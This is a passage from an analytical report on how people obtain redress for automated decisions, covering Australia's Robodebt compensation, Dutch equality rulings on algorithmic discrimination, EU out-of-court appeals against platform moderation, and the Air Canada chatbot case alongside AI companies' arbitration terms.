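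The Royal Commission also uncovered evidence that the claimants had lacked in 2021. Their lawyers appealed against the first settlement in September 2024, the government agreed to the second in 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people registered, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, which is fewer than a third of the 433,000 who received unlawful demands. Compensation therefore averages A$3,800 per registrant, and anyone who missed the final registration date in May 2026 gets no share.

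Like the Horizon claimants, people who registered can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The lawyers running the scheme expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying assessed claims in mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in late 2016 could therefore wait more than 11 years for full compensation.

### Whether an ombudsman suits systemic faults

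An ombudsman can investigate how a system treats everyone based on a few hundred complaints, without waiting for someone to sue. Robodebt supports this part of the case for ombudsmen, since the Ombudsman's office spotted the pattern quickly. The office persuaded the department to improve its letters and its help for recipients, but these changes made an unlawful system easier to use when the department needed to stop using it.

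A firmer report might have ended the scheme, even though the Ombudsman could not give orders. The government stopped relying solely on averaging eight weeks after it received the Solicitor-General's advice, before any court had ruled against the practice. An ombudsman's opinion carries less legal weight than the Solicitor-General's, and ministers in 2017 were publicly committed to Robodebt, so they might well have kept defending it. But a public finding that averaging was probably unlawful would have given recipients and their lawyers grounds to sue two years earlier.

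Parliament has since passed a law, which the government introduced in response to the Royal Commission, requiring officials to use their best endeavours to assist an Ombudsman investigation. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* explains that officials should hand over any information that could reasonably be relevant, even if the Ombudsman did not specifically request it. The New Daily (2025) reports that the office will also receive A$2.3 million over four years. These changes should make it harder to conceal legal advice, but a dishonest official could still try, and the Ombudsman still cannot order a department to stop.

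The current Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, has been more willing to address legality. In August 2025 his office found that an automated system had unlawfully cancelled 964 jobseekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025). A second report followed that December, and the responsible department accepted the recommendations addressed to it. This is an improvement, although the cancellations had continued for more than two years.

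Australia's telecom ombudsman can refer a systemic issue to a regulator with enforcement powers. A public ombudsman could similarly have the power to pause the collection of automated debts while a tribunal decides whether they are lawful. Governments would object that an unelected official could hold up a valid programme, but they could still recover the money after the pause. Wrongly collecting A$6,500 from someone who has just lost her job can do harm that a refund years later does not repair.

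Robodebt's central fault was also unusually easy to check, because anyone with a year of payslips could use simple arithmetic to see that averaging gave the wrong answer. If a department used a machine-learning model to estimate debts, the Ombudsman would probably need specialist staff and access to the model to find a comparable error. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, or giving an existing body that job. Such audits could supply the technical evidence, but the Ombudsman would still have to be willing to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

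## Dutch equality rulings on algorithmic discrimination

Someone who suspects that software works badly on people of her skin colour has only her own experience as evidence, whereas a year of payslips was enough to show Robodebt's error. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that hears discrimination complaints, can help her by shifting the burden of proof. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation she complains about has to show that it did not discriminate.

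### How the Institute decides

Complaining to the Institute is free. A rejected job applicant can ask for its written opinion without going to court, according to Law & More's *Discrimination in recruitment*. The opinion is not binding, and the Institute cannot impose fines or award damages, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022).

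Organisations often act on the opinions anyway. According to an outside evaluation covering 2017 to 2022, summarised by the Dutch interior minister, Rijkaart (2025), in *Reactie op evaluaties College voor de Rechten van de Mens*, organisations took measures in response to more than three quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination. However, the Institute issued only about 150 opinions a year, despite receiving many enquiries, and regularly missed its target times.

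Equality law protects people on listed grounds, such as sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. With algorithms, the usual problem is indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, a Dutch legal article on collective claims, gives the example of an insurer that based life insurance premiums partly on postcode. In 2014 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered this indirect discrimination because postcodes correlate with ethnicity.

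The courts have not settled how large the disadvantage must be. Some scholars suggest that it is large enough if the protected group's chance of a good outcome is at most 75% of other people's. If a hiring algorithm accepts 20% of men and 14% of women, a woman's chance is 14 ÷ 20 = 70% of a man's, which would qualify. But a complainant needs less than this to shift the burden of proof, because she only has to make discrimination plausible.

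A person who suspects algorithmic discrimination has no right under equality law to inspect the algorithm, as the EU's Court of Justice made clear in 2011 and 2012. But an organisation's refusal to supply information can count against it, and *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) explains that a refusal can even be enough to shift the burden of proof to the organisation. A single rejection is not usually enough to establish a presumption of discrimination. In an exceptional case from 2023, an automated system rejected a job applicant who had supplied only a name and an age, although the vacancy was still open. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights presumed discrimination because the system had almost no other information on which to base the rejection.

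Lawyers differ on what the organisation has to show. Law & More writes that an employer must rule out any influence of the protected characteristic on its choice. According to *Collectief procederen*, most lawyers agree that the employer only has to raise serious doubt about the presumption. The second standard is much easier to meet, especially for an organisation that holds all the records.

### The student and the exam software

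Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU), took her exams at home during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, software that monitors students through their webcams and has to detect a face before it lets them in. Pocornie, who is Black, said it often failed to detect hers and gave messages such as "room too dark". It also shut her out several times during an exam, so she had to log in again.

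The university denied that Pocornie's skin colour had caused her trouble logging in. It said other students had trouble logging in too, and that Proctorio had told it an outside investigation had found nothing wrong. The Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group, helped Pocornie take her case to the Institute, according to Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023).

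In December 2022 the Institute gave an interim opinion in her favour. Its press release appears in PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Both sides agreed that the software had caused her trouble several times, and academic studies had found that face detection generally works worse on people with darker skin. The Institute let her rely on this general research because she had no effective way to examine Proctorio herself.

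The university's evidence was not good enough to answer this. Nobody could check the outside investigation because it was not public, and the university's own data did not adequately compare Pocornie with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce more. This was the first time anyone had raised a presumption of algorithmic discrimination before the Institute.

In its final opinion in October 2023, the Institute found against Pocornie on the software. According to Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, the university had produced further login data, and the Institute accepted that other causes explained her problems, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) reported that the opinion did not rule out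 that such software might discriminate in other situations.

*Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies* accuses the Institute of taking the companies' word over Pocornie's. This is a little unfair, because the Institute had refused to rely on Proctorio's unpublished investigation and had asked for data about what happened to her. A better objection is that her glasses and her skin colour may both have contributed, since glasses may confuse a face detector more often on a dark face than on a light one. Comparing her with the average student would not reveal this. The university could have tested it by asking volunteers with different skin colours to log in over the same connection, with and without glasses.

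The Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) did not blame the university for failing to test the software before using it. It accepted that, under the pressure of the pandemic, the university had relied on what Proctorio told it. This is more lenient than the Institute's guidance for employers, in which it tells them that they are responsible if an algorithm they use discriminates, even by accident.

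Pocornie did win on the handling of her complaint, which VU Amsterdam had left for seven months. Ad Valvas reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. In its own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university said only that it had not handled the complaint "with sufficient care". It apologised to her and promised to review its complaint procedures.

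### Job advertisements on Facebook

The Institute's best-known algorithm case began in 2023, when two organisations, rather than an individual victim, complained about how Facebook distributes job advertisements. They were Global Witness, a campaign group that investigates companies, and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation.

Global Witness had placed advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in the Netherlands, France and four other countries, then checked the figures Facebook gives advertisers on who saw them. Facebook showed an advertisement for mechanics to men 96% of the time and one for receptionists to women 97% of the time, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a statement by the complainants' lawyers. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in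 its advertising model* reports that, in all six countries combined, men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs and women 78.6% of the audience for stereotypically female ones.

These gaps are far larger than the 75% test requires. Assuming equal numbers of men and women use Facebook, a woman's chance of seeing the mechanic advertisement was about 4% of a man's (4 ÷ 96). For the stereotypically female jobs, a man's chance was 27% of a woman's (21.4 ÷ 78.6).

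Meta, which owns Facebook, has said publicly that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender, including in France and the Netherlands (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*). This does not answer the complaint, because the advertiser's choices are only the first stage of targeting. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* explains that platforms then carry out a second round without the advertiser's knowledge. Facebook's algorithm learns from clicks, so if men click on mechanic jobs more often, it shows those jobs to more men, and women get fewer chances to click.

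In February 2025 the Institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender. Prakken d'Oliveira reports that Global Witness's research established a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use gender data and did not refute the claim that this could reinforce stereotypes. The Institute said Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it.

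Meta could have argued that it was showing people the jobs most likely to interest them. This might sometimes be an objective justification, but past clicks are a poor guide to interest when the algorithm has already determined who sees which jobs. Meta was also much better placed than the university to investigate, because it built the system and held the data.

Meta declined to comment on the opinion, according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. The Institute has no power to issue orders, although the article says it "ordered" Meta to change the algorithm. Experts told CNN, in a report carried by KVIA, that a court would have to consider the opinion if someone sued. It is unclear whether Meta changed anything in response.

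France's Defender of Rights, a public body that deals with discrimination complaints, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's organisations. The Defender gave Meta three months to make its display of job advertisements non-discriminatory, HCAMag reported. Meta publicly rejected the decision that November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

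The French decision gives only limited support to the Dutch one, because both cases drew on Global Witness's research. But AlgorithmWatch had also found discriminatory delivery in its own experiment with job advertisements on Facebook and Google. Meta can evidently change how it distributes advertisements when it has to. MediaLaws notes that Meta agreed to develop a new system for delivering housing advertisements to settle a lawsuit brought by the US Justice Department.

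### Why the group succeeded where the student failed

Suppose a face detector fails on 4% of logins by light-skinned students and 8% of logins by dark-skinned students. Half of the dark-skinned students' failures would have happened even if the detector worked as well for them as for light-skinned students. The group figures don't show which failures those were, so when one student complains, the university may be able to blame her internet connection.

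Meta could not give that kind of answer, because the complaint was about the overall pattern. An individual woman's reasons for not seeing one advertisement would not explain why the audience was 96% male. *Collectief procederen* describes a similar European case from 1989, in which a trade union used a sample of employees to show that women at a company earned less on average than men. The burden of proof then shifted to the employer, although nobody had explained how the company set each person's pay.

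Only the advertiser could see the audience figures, so Facebook's users could not produce them, and an outside organisation, Global Witness, became an advertiser to get them. A woman who never saw the mechanic advertisement had no reason to complain about it. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out that people can sometimes recognise human discrimination from the person's behaviour, while algorithmic discrimination is mostly invisible.

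Dutch law also allowed the complaint to go ahead without a victim. Associations and foundations can ask the Institute for an opinion if their statutes commit them to protecting the people whom equality law covers. EU law only requires member states to let organisations support or represent a victim who consents, though most states go further.

This method works only if outsiders can use the system and see its results for many people. Anyone can buy an advertisement, but sending a bank hundreds of invented loan applications could be illegal, and nobody outside a tax office can run its fraud model. For systems like these, a complaints body would need the power to demand results broken down by group from the organisation. Otherwise, it can examine only the systems that campaigners can access and afford to test.

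### What an opinion cannot do

The Institute's opinions do not award compensation, so anyone who wants damages has to go to court, where the opinion may help. In the Facebook case, it would be hard to identify whom to compensate, because no record shows which women would have applied for a job they never saw advertised.

An opinion is more useful to a company that wants to comply. Breeze, a Dutch dating app, suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged non-white users and asked the Institute for an opinion. In 2023 the Institute said that Breeze could and must correct this. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) welcomes the clarification that such a correction is not positive discrimination, even if it helps the users who previously lost out. But it criticises the Institute for not examining whether Breeze had an objective justification, which left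 open whether the original algorithm was illegal.

Equality law also leaves out many harms. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that equality law focuses on protected characteristics, so other unfair distinctions may not be covered. If an energy supplier's faulty model overcharges customers of every background by £40, they have no discrimination claim. The same is true of a woman who is refused a car loan because a scoring system confused her with a stranger.

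### Whether to shift the burden for other AI harms

The main argument for shifting the burden of proof more widely is that the firm usually has the evidence and the person harmed does not. This is true whether a model discriminates or miscalculates. South Korea already presumes causation in some pollution cases for a similar reason. Pocornie's case shows that a respondent can still win if it produces relevant data.

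Critics can reply that shifting the burden of proof does not by itself make rulings more accurate. Suppose 1,000 people complain about AI decisions, 300 of them are right, and no usable records exist. All 1,000 lose under the ordinary burden, 300 of them wrongly, whereas all 1,000 win if the burden shifts in every case, 700 of them wrongly.

If the new rule makes firms keep records, those records lead to correct decisions in 900 of the cases, and the other 100 contain the same mix of complaints, then only about 70 people win wrongly. The case for shifting the burden therefore depends largely on how firms respond. Firms have a strong reason to keep the model, the inputs and the result if they lose whenever they cannot explain a decision, but a reason to keep as little as possible if they win.

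In discrimination law, a gap between two groups is a recognised warning sign, but it is harder to say which facts should shift the burden of proof for other harms. If a refusal alone were enough, every rejected borrower could make the lender defend its model. Similarly, studies showing that face detection works worse on dark skin could support a complaint against almost any organisation that uses it. The Institute also required Pocornie to show that she had had trouble with the software herself. A rule for other harms could likewise require evidence of a specific problem, such as a bill that does not match the contract or a credit file containing someone else's debt.

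Some firms would struggle to meet a shifted burden of proof even if they had done nothing wrong. A small lender that bought its model would need a contract requiring the developer to supply test results and records. In discrimination cases, a firm may also need data about ethnicity to show that its model treats ethnic groups alike, but EU data protection law generally forbids firms to process such data. By contrast, an energy supplier accused of overcharging can answer the complaint with the contract, the meter readings and the bill.

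## Out-of-court appeals against platform moderation in the EU

The private bodies that review social media companies' decisions in the EU can rule for the user if the platform doesn't send them the disputed post, and they do so thousands of times a year. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights can similarly count an organisation's refusal to supply information against it. But platforms don't have to obey the private bodies' rulings, so a user who wins may still be locked out of her account.

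Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, created the system of out-of-court appeals against platform moderation. Platforms remove so many posts, suspend so many accounts and reject so many reports about other people's posts that they rely heavily on automated systems. Few people would go to court over a photograph that a filter misclassified as pornography. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions enforced their own terms and conditions, according to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe.

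### How an appeal works

National regulators certify the dispute bodies for up to five years at a time. According to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a body must be independent of both platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and pay its members in a way that doesn't depend on who wins. A certificate from one country is valid throughout the EU, and users can choose any body that covers their platform, language and type of dispute.

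Suppose an automated check suspends a bakery's Instagram account for fraud. The law lets the owner go to a dispute body without first appealing to Instagram. If she chooses the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, she fills in a free online form. The Centre checks that it covers her kind of dispute, then asks Instagram for the last post that led to the suspension. Its staff compare the post with Instagram's own rules, taking human rights into account, and tell both sides their decision. If Instagram sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a "default decision" in her favour.

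Dispute bodies normally have 90 days to decide, and up to 180 for highly complex cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, gives an average of 65 days.

The Centre's staff can read the post and apply the rule again without knowing whether software or a person suspended the bakery's account, or how the software works. This makes a moderation decision much easier to review than a credit score, if the platform hands over the post.

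A platform cannot opt out of Article 21. Both sides must engage with the dispute settlement body "in good faith", although a platform may refuse to engage if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved. Unlike the Financial Ombudsman Service, the body cannot impose a settlement on the platform, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

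Out-of-court appeals do not cover every user. Appeals Centre Europe does not take disputes about hacked accounts or impersonation, and Hungary's dispute body has rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after it was hacked. But coverage is growing. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), an Irish body, began taking complaints about illegal content, including deepfakes, on 8 September 2026.

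### What the bodies decided

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, is the fullest comparison of the dispute bodies. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice to platforms. Both organisations would gain if platforms took the system more seriously, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's argument that the system also benefits platforms. But the paper also reports figures unfavourable to User Rights, and Appeals Centre Europe's data show a similar pattern.

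| | User Rights, 2025 | Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | 8,749 | More than 24,000 |
| Disputes turned away | 4,281 | Nearly half |
| Decided for the user, including defaults | 84.4% | 88% |
| Decided for the user after a review of the substance | 72.1% | 59% |
| Decided without the necessary information | 66% of decisions on restricted content | 72% of all decisions |

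About half of the cases that User Rights turned away fell outside Article 21, which suggests that many users don't know what the system covers. The 88% figure for Appeals Centre Europe combines 7,378 default decisions with 1,714 in which it sided with users after seeing the content. It agreed with the platform in the other 1,193.

When Appeals Centre Europe could see the content, it sided with users in 63% of cases about reported posts that a platform had left up, 52% of cases about removed posts and 35% of cases about suspended accounts.

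Demand has grown quickly. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) counts more than 65,000 disputes since November 2024, 43,000 of them in the year to September 2026. Users challenged far more decisions through platforms' own appeal systems. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites a Commission figure of 165 million over two years, or roughly 2,500 for every dispute at the Centre.

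Part of the reason is that platforms hide the option. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a paper by ten of the dispute bodies, gives an example in which a user who loses an internal appeal sees only a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". She has to click it to learn that dispute bodies exist.

### Why 84.4% is not an error rate

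The share of moderation decisions that platforms get wrong could be far lower than User Rights' 84.4%, because people who think they have been treated unfairly are much more likely to complain.

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. One in 100 of the people it treated wrongly goes to a dispute body, as does one in 10,000 of the people it treated correctly. The body therefore receives

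50,000 ÷ 100 = 500 justified complaints

and

950,000 ÷ 10,000 = 95 unjustified ones.

If it decides every case correctly, users win 500 of the 595 cases (84%), even though the platform was right in 95% of its decisions.

Default decisions raise the rate further. Eder and colleagues report that when User Rights lacked the information for a full review of restricted content, it ruled for the complainant in nearly 100% of cases. Such a ruling means that the platform failed to justify its decision to User Rights, though the decision may still have been correct.

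Even the 59% that Appeals Centre Europe found after seeing the content is weak evidence about ordinary moderation. Three campaign groups that look for hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes it reviewed, roughly a third of the total, and the Centre agreed with them 68% of the time. These groups search for posts that platforms have missed, so their success rate mainly reflects how well they find such posts.

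The overturn rate can also change because the mix of cases changes, even when moderation stays the same. In the year to September 2026, Appeals Centre Europe overturned about three quarters of the decisions it could review, up from 59%. It had begun accepting disputes about scams in December 2025, and by March they were its largest category of eligible cases. It sided with the user in 80% of its first 45 decisions on suspected scams that platforms had left up, so the growth in scam cases may explain part of the rise.

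The Commission's figures are less damning. Platforms reversed about 30% of the decisions that users challenged internally, and dispute bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the disputes they resolved. The Commission counted only about 1,800 out-of-court cases, far fewer than the bodies report, probably because it used a different period or definition. But both percentages cover only decisions that somebody challenged. To estimate the error rate across all moderation decisions, a regulator would need to have independent reviewers check a random sample.

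### Why platforms withhold the content

Suspended accounts are the largest source of default decisions. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta, which owns both platforms, supplied the content in fewer than 100. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, even when the user has provided the details the platforms agreed would be enough. Sometimes they send only the short description on the user's profile, which is hardly any help in judging whether the user broke a rule.

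Platforms also argue that many suspensions fall outside Article 21 because they punish behaviour, while the article covers decisions about information that users share. This is right in some cases, and the ODS Network accepts that bodies should reject disputes about spreading malware or running several accounts to inflate a post's popularity. But platforms also apply the argument to people suspended for repeatedly posting forbidden content. A suspension for five posts is still a decision about those posts, and the user should be able to ask whether all five broke the rules.

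Some platforms refuse to discuss a penalty that has already ended. In one case, a user wrote about a candidate six days before an election. The platform removed the post the next day and restored it two days after the vote, then told the dispute body that nothing was left to resolve. If that argument succeeded, a platform could avoid review by keeping its penalties short, even when a few days are enough to do harm.

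Privacy is a more serious objection, because a disputed comment may be part of a conversation among people who never agreed to share it with a dispute body. In 2025 YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe no content, and the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. A YouTube spokesperson said the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began sending content. A platform and a dispute body can therefore overcome this problem if both want to. YouTube still says that comments on its videos fall outside the law.

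Users often can't fill the gap with their own evidence. The German organisation HateAid (2025) tested the system by reporting posts that its lawyers considered very probably illegal. Incomplete replies and missing reference numbers made it nearly impossible to follow up on platforms' decisions or preserve evidence. A suspended user may be unable to open her account to see which post led to the suspension.

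### Whether users get what they asked for

User Rights uses two measures of what happens after a complaint. Its compliance rate is the share of cases in which the platform ends up treating the content as User Rights thinks it should, including cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Its success rate for complainants is the share of cases in which the user gets what she wanted, either because the platform gives in before a ruling or because it carries out a ruling in her favour.

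In a hypothetical set of 100 complaints, the platform concedes 30 immediately. User Rights sides with the user in another 40, and the platform carries out 10 of those rulings. User Rights agrees with the platform in the remaining 30. The compliance rate is 30 + 10 + 30 = 70%, but only 30 + 10 = 40% of complainants get what they wanted.

The real figures vary enormously between platforms.

| | Compliance rate | Success rate for complainants |
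|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Nearly 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | Not given | 53% |
| Meta | About 13% | Under 7% |
| All platforms | 64.9% | Not given |

The compliance rate gives a platform credit for cases in which it only had to leave things as they were, while the success rate makes it look bad for resisting complaints that were wrong. The share of rulings against a platform that it carries out would be more informative. In the invented example, the platform carries out only 10 of 40 such rulings, or 25%, although its compliance rate is 70%.

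Meta's results are poor whichever measure is used. Users complained about both TikTok and Meta to the same body under the same law, so much of the difference between their results probably comes from how the companies respond. Some of it may come from the types of case, since account suspensions seem especially hard to get reviewed.

Appeals Centre Europe sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' complaints, and knows of only a handful that they carried out. In March 2026 another organisation complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to fabricate a newsreader's words about the war in Ukraine. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April.

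The Centre's rulings sometimes get content restored. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude blurred as the rules required. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

### Who pays, and what the fees reward

Users pay nothing or a small charge to appeal. If the user wins, the platform must pay the dispute body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) write that in practice platforms pay the fees whichever side wins. They argue that these fees now encourage the eleven certified bodies to handle as many cases as possible instead of deciding them well.

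A related concern is that the fees reward bodies for finding against platforms. Charging in every case, rather than only when users win, removes one obvious reason to favour users. But users choose the body, and they may prefer one known for ruling their way, which would then earn more because it handles more cases.

The law limits this incentive by forbidding bodies to charge more than their costs. Appeals Centre Europe sided with the platform in about two thirds of the suspension cases it could review, so its results don't suggest that it simply gives users what they want. Default decisions are the stronger reason for concern, because they require little judgment, nearly always favour the user and still earn a fee. *Service Fees*, the price rules of the Italian body ADR Center, defines a basic case as one that takes at most two hours of professional work. A default decision should take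 much less time, and regulators could check that its price reflects this.

Platforms want to know more about how dispute settlement bodies set their prices. The ODS Network says national regulators should judge whether fees are reasonable, so that bodies don't have to argue about each bill. The Network has a financial interest in this position, but platforms also benefit financially from disputing bills. Some platforms have restored a user's account after a body contacted them, then refused to pay because no dispute remained.

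Appeals Centre Europe began with a one-off grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, according to RTÉ, but now relies on case fees. Its many rulings against Meta suggest that the grant did not lead to favourable treatment.

### What the Commission and the courts have done

In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's internal appeals made it hard for users to explain why they disagreed with a decision, EUbusiness reported. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to simplify how people report illegal content and challenge its decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Its reporting tool must be no more than two clicks away, down from 11 to 20.

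These changes should help people who give up before they finish a complaint. But they concern Meta's own reporting and appeal systems, and don't oblige Meta to send content to dispute bodies or follow those bodies' rulings. A German court decision against TikTok is limited in the same way. The Higher Regional Court of Bamberg objected that users could easily miss the proper way to report illegal content, according to heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg*.

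The meaning of "good faith" is still in dispute. The ODS Network wants regulators to confirm that platforms must say whether they will carry out each ruling and give specific reasons if they refuse. It also argues that platforms should normally comply. Requiring a reply seems a reasonable reading of good faith. A general duty to comply is harder to reconcile with a law that expressly denies the dispute settlement bodies the power to make binding rulings, so EU legislators may have to create that duty if they want it.

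The Commission has published a *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which sets out possible measures to improve the system. Regulators, platforms and dispute bodies are discussing recommendations on good practice. The DSA lists carrying out the dispute bodies' rulings as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks they pose to society, and platforms must publish the share of rulings they carry out. The Commission could use that information to investigate a platform that ignores nearly all rulings, without having to enforce any single one.

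### When a default ruling helps

A default ruling is supposed to stop a firm from winning by not responding. Under Article 21, however, a platform loses very little if it stays silent, because it owes the fee anyway, can ignore the result, and avoids the work of finding the disputed post.

Suppose 1,000 people challenge their suspensions and 350 of them were wrongly suspended, in line with the 35% that Appeals Centre Europe found in the few cases it could review. If the platform sends the dispute body no information about the cases, the body rules for all 1,000 people. If the platform then ignores every ruling, the 350 stay suspended, and nobody knows which people they are.

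If the rulings were binding, the platform would have to restore all 1,000 accounts, including 650 that it had good reason to suspend, some of which might belong to fraudsters. But binding rulings, like a shift in the burden of proof, would give the platform a strong reason to supply the evidence, and the body could then restore only the 350 accounts suspended without good reason.

Making default decisions binding would be much riskier when a user wants someone else's post removed. If the platform did not respond, a third person would lose her post without anyone having checked whether it broke a rule. Around 1,100 of the Appeals Centre's default decisions were about posts that platforms had left up. In these cases, a regulator could fine the platform for withholding the content and leave the post alone until somebody had read it.

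The same distinction applies to other automated decisions. If a bank won't explain why its software froze a customer's account, an ombudsman can order the bank to release the money, as long as nobody else has a claim to it. A payment or a fresh decision would be a safer default when an employer won't explain why its software rejected an applicant, because ordering the employer to hire her could take the job from someone else.

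## Arbitration and online tribunals in disputes over chatbots

In February 2024 a public tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, that handles small claims online awarded an airline passenger C$812.02 because a chatbot had given bad advice. Americans who use the best-known chatbots may find it harder to get a public decision, because several AI companies' terms send disputes to private arbitration.

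### The Air Canada chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a C$200 coupon.

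Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and the tribunal decided the case from documents.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. He found that Air Canada had taken too little care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied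 on the chatbot's answer and lost money.

The airline also weakened its case by relying on contract terms it did not produce. It gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way before taxes. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. He seems to have added up the ticket prices wrongly and awarded Moffatt C$10 too little. The tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, a total of C$1,640.36, but the decision gives C$1,630.36.

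This case was easy because Moffatt could complain about the airline without finding out who had built the chatbot, had a screenshot of its answer, and had lost the difference between two prices. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, but Rivers could decide the case without knowing. The order helped only one passenger, however. The airline had said it would look at updating the chatbot, but nothing required it to find other people who had received the same advice.

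### What the companies' terms require

The position is different when someone complains about the company that makes the chatbot. The table compares four sets of terms, based on OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), ConductAtlas' third-party summary *Anthropic Consumer Terms*, and CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. The row for Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, describes the terms that two children accepted in 2023 and 2024. The liability cap in that row comes from *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), given by the mother of one of the children.

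| Company | Where most disputes go | Most the company agrees to pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arbitration through National Arbitration and Mediation (NAM) | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Character.AI | Arbitration through JAMS, another provider | $100 |
| Anthropic | Courts in San Francisco | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater |
| X | Courts in Texas | $100 per dispute |

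These caps are low even for small disputes. Someone who pays OpenAI $20 a month could recover at most $240, which is less than Moffatt lost. OpenAI's cap applies only as far as the law allows, so a court or arbitrator might set it aside, especially if someone was injured. But a person deciding whether to complain will see the $100 figure and may not know that the cap might not be enforced.

OpenAI and Character.AI prohibit class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. X also prohibits them in many cases, which shows that a company can block group claims without requiring arbitration. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable* describes a proposed class action from May 2026, in which a user accused OpenAI of letting third parties collect what people typed into ChatGPT. The user estimated that the class contained millions of people and claimed $5,000 for each violation.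 One million such claims would total $5 billion, but most people would probably never sue if each had to bring a separate case.

Users can opt out of OpenAI's arbitration clause within 30 days of opening an account. They can also take individual claims to a small claims court, a route much like Moffatt's. The opt-out has limited use because few people think about lawsuits in their first month with a chatbot, and the harm may come much later. OpenAI has separate terms for users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

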